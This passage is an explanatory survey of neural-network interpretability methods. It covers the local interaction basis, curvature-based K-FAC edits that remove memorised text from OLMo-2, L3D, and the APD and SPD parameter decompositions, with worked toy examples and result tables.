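To test whether the interactions are sparse, the researchers sorted the edges by weight and removed them in groups, taking out as many of the weakest as they could without crossing a threshold for accuracy or loss. Removing the edge from feature j to feature i means calculating i with j set to zero, while every other feature in the next layer still receives j's normal value. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions, provided that an edge's weight is a good guide to its importance. As with other ablations,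 the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

The baseline in every experiment was PCA, which is essentially the first half of the algorithm, so the comparison tests whether using gradients as well as activations gives better features than using activations alone.

### Two small tasks

For modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues used the same five transformers as in their search for modules. Each had one layer and vectors of length 128, started from different random parameters, and learned to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. All five reached 100% accuracy on the test data. Such networks use waves, so the researchers could check the features against those waves.

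LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions. The researchers examined the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP in each network for ones that received input but had no visible effect on later layers. They found about 14 in the PCA bases and 3 in the LIB bases, though the count was rough and more than a third of the PCA cases came from one network. PCA also kept many irrelevant directions in the last layer, but this is weaker evidence for LIB because that layer feeds straight into a matrix multiplication, and running PCA after the multiplication would have removed them.

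The features themselves were about equally easy to interpret. The researchers took the ten most important features in each layer and counted how many had at least 90% of their variance explained by a single wave:

| Network | LIB | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |

LIB's higher total depends entirely on the fifth network, so the researchers concluded that LIB had no consistent advantage. In the edge tests, LIB kept 99.9% accuracy with fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

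The results were clearer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers trained five fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The networks' accuracy was between 46.6% and 48.4%, not far above the 41% that a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of every network. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible edges.

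One chain of strong edges in the LIB graph seemed to separate animals from vehicles. The chain's direction in the final layer, used alone as a classifier, had an AUROC of 0.932, which is the probability of correctly ranking a random animal and a random vehicle. The network's full output scored 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of this feature's variance, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. To test this, the researchers set the feature on each image to its average value for the image's true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention gives the network part of the correct answer, so the rise is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It doesn't rule out a smaller second function, but any accuracy lost by removing one was less than the accuracy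 gained from the correction.

### Two language models

The language models were TinyStories-1M, with 1 million parameters and vectors of length 64, and GPT2-small, with 85 million parameters and vectors of length 768. In a transformer, a feature at one text position can affect features at many later positions, so calculating the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute. The researchers instead estimated the sums they needed from random combinations of positions. For GPT2-small, they ran PCA on 51 million tokens but calculated Jacobians on only 512,000, which still took about 24 GPU-hours.

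The first four LIB features in the middle of GPT2-small were easy to interpret because they tracked position in the text. One marked the first position, one increased steadily along the text, and two rose and fell in waves. Position explained about 97% of the variance in these four directions. However, PCA found very similar features, so the gradient step contributed little.

Most of the other features had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to text that didn't fit this description. The strongest examples for another were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but they didn't explain the text that activated it moderately. This suggests explanations based only on the strongest examples can be misleading.

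The interactions were also hard to interpret. Connections across the attention layers and MLPs were dense, and the researchers could make sense of little beyond the widespread influence of position. But across layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, most features connected to just one feature on the other side, apart from a separate node for the vector's variance.

The edge test on GPT2-small allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, a threshold the paper describes as large and arbitrary. Within that limit, 80% to 95% of the edges could be removed in both LIB and PCA. LIB tended to need fewer edges than PCA in most MLPs and some early attention layers, but the differences were small and noisy. Even with 95% of edges removed, two layers of 768 features would keep about 29,000 connections, far too many to examine by hand.

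LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention layer and MLP of TinyStories-1M. That model's Jacobians came from 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for GPT2-small, so either the smaller model or the larger sample could explain the better result. The researchers didn't repeat the GPT2-small test with more data. They argued that even if more data let them remove 90% of the edges instead of 80%, the graph would still be too dense for the detailed analysis they wanted.

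### Why the language models resisted

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their main mistake was to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A basis for a 768-dimensional space in GPT2-small has at most 768 directions, so if the model represents more features than that in superposition, at least some directions in any basis must mix several features. In Apollo Research's summary of the project, the researchers write that they left superposition out to keep the theory simple and to bet on a different approach from the rest of the field.

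For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features as unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃, spaced 120° apart, and each input activates exactly one of them. The next layer has three ReLU neurons, each with a different feature vector as its weights. When u₁ is active, the first neuron receives 1 and the other two receive −½, so only the first fires. The same holds for u₂ and u₃ with their own neurons, so the network recovers all three features perfectly.

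The interaction basis can't find these features. If all three are equally common, their mean is zero and

G = (u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ)/3 = ½I,

where I is the identity matrix. The gradient on each input is the vector of the active feature, so M is also ½I. Its two eigenvalues are equal, which is the exception to the invariance result, and any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid interaction basis. None of these pairs separates the three features.

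The true Hessian does contain the missing information. The first neuron's output depends on its weights only when u₁ is active, so the Hessian curves along u₁ and is flat in the perpendicular direction. The same holds for the other two neurons and their features. Three of the six weight directions are therefore constrained, and they point exactly along the features. The factored Hessian gives all six directions the same curvature of ⅓, because averaging the activations and Jacobians separately discards the fact that each neuron's gradient appears only with its own feature. In this case, the independence assumption removes the information about the features before the algorithm searches for a basis. Bushnaq and colleagues had already suggested that dropping the independence assumptions might require an overcomplete basis, one with more directions than dimensions.

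The results on real networks fit this explanation but don't establish it. The small tasks need only a few frequencies or ten categories, so their features could plausibly fit in the available dimensions. In GPT2-small, the features that LIB did isolate track position, which has a value at every token and so is unlikely to share directions with rarer features. The researchers also found features from sparse autoencoders, the usual tool of sparse dictionary learning, subjectively easier to understand than those from LIB. Sparse autoencoders allow more features than dimensions, but they differ from LIB in other ways that could explain the advantage, such as being trained to keep few features active at once.

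The method's failure on language models may also have causes other than superposition. For a single input, the SVD of the Jacobian gives the sparsest possible interactions, but different inputs can require different bases. LIB combines the Jacobians from all inputs to choose one compromise basis, and the researchers haven't proved that this basis gives the sparsest interactions overall. This is a particular concern for attention, because the connections between positions change from text to text. The small Jacobian sample for GPT2-small may also have added noise. No experiment separated these possible causes, for example by running LIB on a trained network whose superposed features were already known.

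Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to extend the method to overcomplete bases, but its algebra doesn't apply to them directly. With more directions than dimensions, an activation vector no longer has unique coordinates. In the example above, u₁ also equals −u₂ − u₃, so the vector could represent one active feature or two features with negative values. Eigenvectors don't determine which description is right, so a method that allows superposition needs another rule, such as preferring the description with the fewest active features.

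## Splitting weights by the curvature of the loss

The interaction basis uses the two K-FAC factors to choose coordinates for a layer's activations. The same factors can also split a weight matrix into pieces, ranked by how sharply the loss curves along each one. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* and found that deleting the flattest pieces stopped a language model from reciting most of its memorised text. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) used the slope of the loss on individual inputs instead of its average curvature, because they wanted to find separate circuits.

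### Ranking the pieces of a weight matrix

For a weight matrix W, let A be the average product of the activations entering it and G the average product of the gradients at its outputs. Merullo and colleagues calculated the gradients for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, then

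W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each piece responds to activations along vⱼ and changes the output along uᵢ. Under the K-FAC approximation, the curvature of the loss along the piece is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the pairs (i, j) with the largest products, enough to account for a chosen share of the total, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires a total of at least 30, so only the first pair is needed. Keeping 80% requires at least 40, so the first two pairs are needed.

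This ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ. To second order, deleting a piece moves the predictions away from the original ones by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². The edit would delete a piece with a product of 4 and a coefficient of 2, which moves the predictions by 8, before a piece with a product of 9 and a coefficient of 0.1, which moves them by only 0.045. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the method, proposes multiplying the product by Cᵢⱼ², but it lists only the results it expects from the original paper and no measurements of its own.

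The ranking also depends on arbitrary scales that the interaction basis was designed to remove. In the model Merullo and colleagues edited, each hidden neuron in an MLP multiplies the output of an "up" matrix by the output of a gate, so doubling its up weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the model's output unchanged, as the equivalent rescaling does for a ReLU neuron. This rescaling halves the gradient at the up matrix's output for that neuron, which changes G and can therefore change which pieces the edit deletes.

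### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier research had associated memorisation with high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) proposed measuring how strongly a network has memorised a training example by the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A similar argument applies to the weights. If a network has memorised one exact example, a small change to the relevant weights can break the recall and make the loss on that example rise sharply, so it may seem odd to look for memorised text in the flattest directions.

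The explanation is that K-FAC averages over many examples. Suppose there are 100 examples and two directions in parameter space. All the examples use a shared mechanism that lies along the first direction, and one memorised example depends on the second:

| | Curvature along shared direction | Curvature along memory direction |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised example | 1 | 25 |
| Each of the other 99 | 1 | 0 |
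| Average | 1 | 0.25 |

The memory direction is 25 times as sharp as the shared direction for the memorised example alone, but only a quarter as sharp on average, so the edit deletes the memory direction first.

An example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is never negative along any direction, so averaging can dilute the sharp directions of different examples but cannot cancel them, although Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, describe the dilution as a factor of roughly one over the number of examples. The dilution is weaker when memorised examples share directions. If five of the 100 examples relied on the same memory direction, each with a curvature of 25, the average would be 1.25, and the edit would delete the shared mechanism before the memory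 direction.

An average of 0.25 could also come from 100 examples with a curvature of 0.25 each. A flat direction could therefore affect the loss on very few examples or affect it slightly on many, and the average curvature cannot distinguish between these cases. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, states that the first is true.

### Removing memorised text

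Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data. They calculated A and G from about 20 million tokens. To find memorised passages, they gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it correctly predicted each of the next 48. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages and used half to choose the settings and half for testing. A second test set contained 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could reproduce exactly.

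Before editing anything, they compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different eigenvectors of A. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, activation along the bottom half of the eigenvectors was 23.1% higher on memorised text, and activation along the top tenth was 26% higher on ordinary text. In the bands between, the higher the band, the stronger the activation on ordinary text relative to memorised text. Both kinds of text activated eigenvectors at both ends of the spectrum, but to different degrees.

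The researchers then edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask over individual weights that raises the loss on a list of memorised texts while keeping it low on other text. They also tried deleting the smallest parts of a matrix's SVD, which needs data only to choose the settings. The table shows the share of texts that each model still reproduced exactly and its perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

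| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

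The quotations are the most interesting test because none of the methods had used them. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, while the K-FAC edit removed most of them. This suggests that many memorised texts share something that a researcher can target without listing the texts. The K-FAC edit still needed some known memorised passages, which the researchers used to choose the layers and the share of curvature to keep.

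The evidence that curvature is the right way to find these weights is weaker. On the 7B model, the SVD edit did about as well as K-FAC without using activations or gradients, and K-FAC was clearly better only on the quotations in the 1B model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular vectors of a weight matrix may happen to line up with directions of high curvature, but they didn't test this directly.

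The edit also raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, which means that the average loss rose by about 0.18 per token. This is more than the 0.1 that Bushnaq and colleagues called a large threshold in their GPT2-small experiments, so the deleted pieces were not strictly free directions. Curvature describes the effect of small changes, but setting a coefficient to zero can be a large change, and the edit zeroes many coefficients at once.

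Some of the memorised text could also still be recovered. When the researchers perturbed the positions of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because a mislabelled image has a true label that the network might recover. Merullo and colleagues trained ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. After the K-FAC edit, the share of these images that received their false label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that received their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also improved, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The curvature information does seem to have helped here, because the SVD edit removed just as many false labels but recovered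 fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

### What else the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues also measured how much of its original accuracy the edited 7B model kept on other tasks:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
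| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model seems to do worse at mathematics mainly because it miscalculates. In one word problem about sheep, it set out the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. BalancedSubnet lowered it only to 61.0%, so removing memorised text doesn't necessarily damage arithmetic this much.

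Accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant article. The model retained common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones, such as the chief executives of companies, where accuracy fell by 78% relative to the original model. This fits the averaging argument, since fewer training examples use the weights for a rare fact.

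Logical reasoning was more robust, and accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. But there were exceptions among the 27 tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning suite. Accuracy on object counting fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, although this task also involves numbers.

Merullo and colleagues are careful not to conclude that language models do arithmetic from memory, because directions with low average curvature could also contain precise and sophisticated structure that the model rarely uses. An exact algorithm for addition would have low average curvature if few tokens in the sample required it. Calculating A and G from text full of sums should then raise the algorithm's curvature, which could protect it from the edit. Merullo and colleagues also warn that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, though they don't think this affects the edit.

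### Tests on smaller networks

Bernstein and colleagues independently tested the link between curvature and memorisation, using the exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network could learn the random labels only by memorising them.

In the first layer, keeping only the top 45 or so eigenvectors preserved nearly all the accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as the researchers kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff kept accuracy high on the real images and low on the noise images. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the edit works only in certain layers.

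A second experiment gave false labels to 10% of the real images. The separation now depended on which data the researchers used to calculate the Fisher matrix. In one of the later layers, it was clear when they used only correctly labelled images and weaker when they included falsely labelled ones. When they edited all the layers together, it disappeared unless they calculated the matrix from correctly labelled images alone. This is a practical problem, because one might want the method to help identify those images. However, Merullo and colleagues calculated curvature from ordinary training data and still removed most of the false labels in their vision transformer, so the problem may depend on the network or the approximation.

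Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to each eigenvector's curvature in the first layer. Real images dominated the top of the spectrum and noise images dominated the bottom, as expected from the averaging argument. But when some labels were false, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in the same proportion across the spectrum, even though keeping only the top eigenvectors still affected the two groups differently. So the dilution of each example's own directions can't be the whole explanation.

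They also removed the sharpest directions of one image at a time. Removing nine directions belonging to a noise image reduced average accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Evidently, memorised examples can share directions, contrary to the simplest version of the argument.

A small linear model shows why deleting flat directions can both help and hurt. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers with variance 1 that identify the example but carry no information about the answer. If some of the n training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

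T · d/(n − r − d − 1),

where T is the total variance of the label noise. With n = 200, r = 9 and d = 90, the reduction is 0.9T.

This calculation assumes that we know which features are barcodes. If we have only the eigenvectors of the data, an informative feature whose variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.69 here, becomes mixed with the barcodes. A useful feature with variance 1.5 would therefore be partly deleted with them. Deleting anything does more harm than good when few labels are wrong, and even when many are wrong, it is best to delete only some of the flat directions. The damage to arithmetic in OLMo-2 may be a similar loss of weak but useful structure.

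The same researchers found a case where deletion partly restored a lost ability. Small transformers trained on a fixed set of regression tasks first learned to solve new tasks from examples in the prompt, then got worse at this as they memorised the training tasks. Deleting all but the top Fisher directions in an MLP recovered about half of the performance lost since the model's best earlier version, but worsened performance on the memorised tasks. The same edit to an attention layer made performance worse.

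These experiments support the general idea, but they don't replicate the language model results, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger networks. Other research applied the same approximation to related problems. *AI Engram* (2026) combines K-FAC with the assumption that the outputs are equally sensitive in every direction to derive a formula for locating memories in a weight matrix. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines new edits to flat directions, rather than deleting those directions, to preserve a model's existing abilities. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a risk in editing these directions, since they can hold arithmetic and rare facts if the data used to measure the curvature contains few examples of them.

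### A few directions for each input

Chrisman and colleagues started from the idea that a parameter direction may matter on some inputs but not on others. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), searches for a set of directions, which they call subnetworks, such that only a few matter on any one input.

For each input x, the method picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it, y_r, as a reference. It then calculates how the parameters would have to change to move the output for x towards or away from the reference:

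g = ∇_θ D(f(x, θ), y_r), evaluated at θ = θ₀.

D is the squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The network's own output for x wouldn't work as the reference, because the gradient would be zero.

The method learns two matrices. The first, V_in, converts g into one number for each subnetwork. The method keeps the largest numbers (the top 10% across a batch) and sets the others to zero. The second matrix, V_out, rebuilds the gradient from the numbers that remain. Training minimises

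‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖,

where Λ makes the selection. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks, and each is a low-rank change to the network's weights. This saves computation, and the researchers also expect a circuit that handles only a few features to have low rank.

For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ as separate outputs, with both weights equal to 1. On the input (2, 0) with reference output (0, 3), the gradient of the squared error is (8, 0). On the input (0, 3) with reference output (2, 0), it is (0, 18). Each gradient needs only one nonzero coefficient if we use the directions w₁ and w₂, but two if we use w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, so the requirement to use few directions selects the first pair.

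Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on four toy networks whose circuits they knew in advance:

- The first network stored five features in two hidden dimensions. L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with an error of 19% that the researchers attribute to interference between features active at the same time.
- The second computed ten different combinations of ten inputs, so its circuits had to share weights. The error was 6.4%, and coefficients calculated from the subnetworks matched the true ones closely (r² = 0.92).
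- The third had 30 inputs that switched on and off in groups of five. L3D recovered the groups, but it needed some spare subnetworks, because without them training often got stuck.
- The fourth calculated the squares of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D found a subnetwork for each square, but the error was 32%. The researchers put much of this down to keeping only the top 10% of the numbers, which with five subnetworks allows half a subnetwork per input on average.

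The method is less convincing on real networks. The researchers split one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. The reconstruction error was 40%, so the subnetworks missed a substantial part of the gradients. Many were easy to describe from the texts they affected most. One was associated with predicting "you" after "Thank", and another with predicting "other" after "each". But these descriptions identify a subnetwork's effect and reveal little about how the attention block produces it. They also rely on the strongest examples, which had been misleading for features in the interaction basis.

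In MobileNetV3-small, an image network, the gradient reconstruction error was lower (23%), but the subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never active. Reconstructing the gradients more accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that the subnetworks will be easier to interpret.

### When the slope is a poor guide

L3D calculates its gradients at the trained parameters, so they describe only the effect of very small parameter changes. If a network's output is w² and w = 1, the slope is 2. Extrapolating in a straight line predicts that setting w to zero lowers the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1.

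The error is worse when a component has saturated. Suppose its value is a = 3 and the output is the smaller of a and 1. A small change in a doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and L3D would assign the component no importance on this input. But removing the component by setting a to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Chrisman and colleagues checked how far they could move the parameters of the first and last toy networks along a subnetwork before unrelated outputs changed. In the first, they could move far enough to switch off one feature's computation completely. In the last, which squares its inputs, large steps began to affect other outputs, though the intended output still changed much more. They acknowledge that switching off a computation is less straightforward in such a network, and that some directions in larger models may be too curved for the method. Comparing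 each input with many random references may average out some of this error, but it can't recover an effect that has no slope at the trained parameters.

### Shared use or separate circuits

The K-FAC edit ranks directions by their average importance, so a mechanism that every input uses is near the top, and the weights for thousands of unrelated facts may be together near the bottom. A direction's rank doesn't show which other directions it works with. L3D is instead meant to separate the individual circuits, but Chrisman and colleagues are unsure how it should treat a circuit that supports every output.

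K-FAC and L3D give different results on the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, where the interaction basis failed. K-FAC can't rank the weight directions there. But the gradient for a single input involves only one neuron's weights, along the active feature, so L3D can reconstruct every gradient exactly from three directions, using one at a time. Those directions identify the three features. L3D doesn't require its directions to be perpendicular, so it can work despite superposition.

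An unreviewed experiment by Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, also suggests that average curvature identifies mechanisms poorly. Mayner grouped the components of 20 small networks that other researchers had already decomposed, then scored how well the groups matched the known mechanisms, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping components by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, while grouping those that mattered on the same inputs scored 0.99.

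## Splitting weights by what each input leaves unused

L3D looks for parameter directions that matter on only a few inputs, but it measures their importance with gradients at the trained parameters, which can miss the effect of removing a component completely. Parameter decomposition tests removal directly. It splits a network's parameters into components so that, on any one input, deleting most of them leaves the output unchanged.

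*Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism for this fact may involve neurons in several layers, but its weights together form one vector in parameter space. Changing the parameters along this vector changes the output on prompts that require the fact, while removing the vector would leave the output on other prompts the same. The data set as a whole therefore constrains this direction, but most individual inputs do not.

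The ordinary learning coefficient can't show what each input leaves unused because it depends on the average loss over all the data. A researcher could measure it on a subset, but would have to choose the subset first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes its method as a search for a single set of vectors in which as many as possible are degenerate on any given input. The method also requires the output to stay the same when an unneeded vector shrinks all the way to zero, not just when it changes slightly.

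### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the components:

1. They sum to the network's parameters.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. The needed components give the original output in combination with any selection of the others.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

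The second and fourth requirements come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the least information to write down. An explanation of what a network does on one input must specify which components it uses and what each of them is. A single component containing the whole network is trivial to specify as the one used but is as complicated as the network, while components of one weight each are simple but the network may use millions of them on one input. A good decomposition lies in between. With 1,000 components, naming one takes about 10 bits, so naming the five used on an input takes about 50.

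The computation on an input includes the nonlinear functions as well as the parameters used. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the length of the parameter description a proxy. They don't have a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

If we measure simplicity by rank, these requirements don't depend on the arbitrary scales that affected the K-FAC edit. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies one row of the incoming matrix by α and divides one column of the outgoing matrix by α. If we apply the same change to every component, each component keeps its rank, the components still sum to the rescaled matrices, and the output after any ablation stays the same. A decomposition that met the requirements before the rescaling therefore still meets them.

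### Removing components in every combination

The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose two components add 3 and −3 to the output. Removing both leaves the output the same, but removing only one changes it by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to explain why removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once is too weak a test.

The cross-shaped landscape isn't part of their argument, but it shows that removing components one at a time is also too weak. Suppose two components can each do the same job, and removing a fraction a of one and b of the other lowers the output from 1 to 1 − ab. The behavioural loss is then a²b². Removing either component alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

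| Test | Components that cancel | Components that can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each alone | Both look needed | Neither looks needed |
| Remove both | Neither looks needed | At least one is needed |
| Try every combination | Both are needed | At least one is needed |

In the second case, the requirement doesn't determine which of the two components counts as needed. It also allows a component to count as needed on an input even when removing only that component has no effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey accept this because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

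The combinations include partial removals. If a component is unneeded, the output should be the same whether the component is at full strength, half strength or zero.

Without this requirement, a decomposition can be a lookup table that explains nothing about how the network works. For every training input, we could invent a component that gives the right output on that input and mark it as needed only there. One last component, marked as never needed, would make all the components sum to the network's parameters. Each input would then use a single component, and removing all the rest would leave the output correct. The stricter test rules this out because restoring some of the other components would usually ruin the output.

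Researchers can also use the same test to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. They could then start with single prompts and build up an account of a whole behaviour.

### Three features in two dimensions

The earlier example of three features at 120° to each other shows what a decomposition should find. The toy model of superposition squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

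x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Let b be zero, and let W have these entries:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.866 | −0.866 |

If feature 1 is 0.8 and the others are zero, then Wx = (0.8, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), and the ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0, 0), which is the original input.

We can split W into three components, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. On this input, multiplying columns 2 and 3 by any factors m₂ and m₃ between 0 and 1 makes the values before the ReLU (0.8, −0.4m₂, −0.4m₃), so the output doesn't change. Removing column 1 reduces the output to zero. The network therefore needs exactly one component whenever a single feature is active.

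An SVD can't find these components because W has rank 2 and an SVD has no more pieces than the rank. One valid SVD uses the two rows as its pieces. Feature 1 needs only the first row, but features 2 and 3 need both, for an average of 1⅔ pieces per input instead of 1.

### Choosing components by attribution

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its components are vectors as large as the whole network. For each input, it estimates every component's effect on the output from gradients, adds up the k components with the largest effects, and runs the network again using only these. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

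- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between the network's parameters and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** is the difference between the network's output and the output of the k selected components.
- **Simplicity** is a penalty on the singular values of the selected components' matrices, which pushes the matrices towards low rank.

The researchers tested APD on a version of the toy model with five features in two dimensions, where the columns of W form a regular pentagon. Each column had a matching component that pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the matching columns were about 11% too short. The researchers suspect that the simplicity penalty was competing with the need to reproduce the output.

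A second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, so each function involved many neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of another function.

The method used too much memory and was too unstable for real networks. Every component took as much memory as the original network, and the results depended heavily on k, the number of components an input should need, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. The gradients could also mislead in the same way as L3D's. Training on the pentagon was so brittle that the researchers had to change how they calculated the attributions.

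### Learning what each input needs

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced APD's large components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Each piece, or subcomponent, has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from and u is the direction it writes to. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 50 outputs, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers, while an APD component takes 50,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can handle superposition. Mechanisms that have higher rank or span several layers correspond to groups of subcomponents.

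SPD also doesn't need k. A small neural network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, where 0 means that the subcomponent can be removed completely and 1 means that it must stay intact. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0.2 allows any strength from 0.2 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives a strength of 0.6.

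The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layerwise + β₃ Σ |g|^p.

The random and layerwise terms measure how much the output changes when SPD randomly weakens subcomponents in all layers at once or in one layer at a time. The last term penalises importance, which encourages SPD to mark as many subcomponents as possible as unneeded. Because this penalty acts on the importances rather than the weights, it removes the pressure that made APD's components too short.

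Random ablation can also handle the earlier example of saturation, where a component with value 3 had no slope because the output couldn't exceed 1. If SPD multiplies the component by m, the output drops below 1 whenever m is less than ⅓. The correct importance is therefore ⅓, because removing two thirds of the component doesn't change the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey repeated the toy model tests. A perfect result would have a similarity and a length ratio of 1:

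| Network | Measure | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Length ratio | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Length ratio | 0.935 | 1.010 |

SPD also gave a different answer from APD for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Both methods split the incoming matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD split the outgoing matrix into 100 parts too, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were all active together, which suggests that a single mechanism copies every neuron's output to the next stage. The researchers think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

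This result also depended on β₃. When it was set too high, SPD split the outgoing matrix into about 100 parts as well. The 2026 paper traced much of this false splitting to a programming choice that let the multipliers fall slightly below zero, and found that correcting it removed most of the problem. SPD succeeded on a three-layer version of the task that had been too hard for APD, but its results on the multilayer networks varied with the random starting point.

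### Searching for the worst ablation

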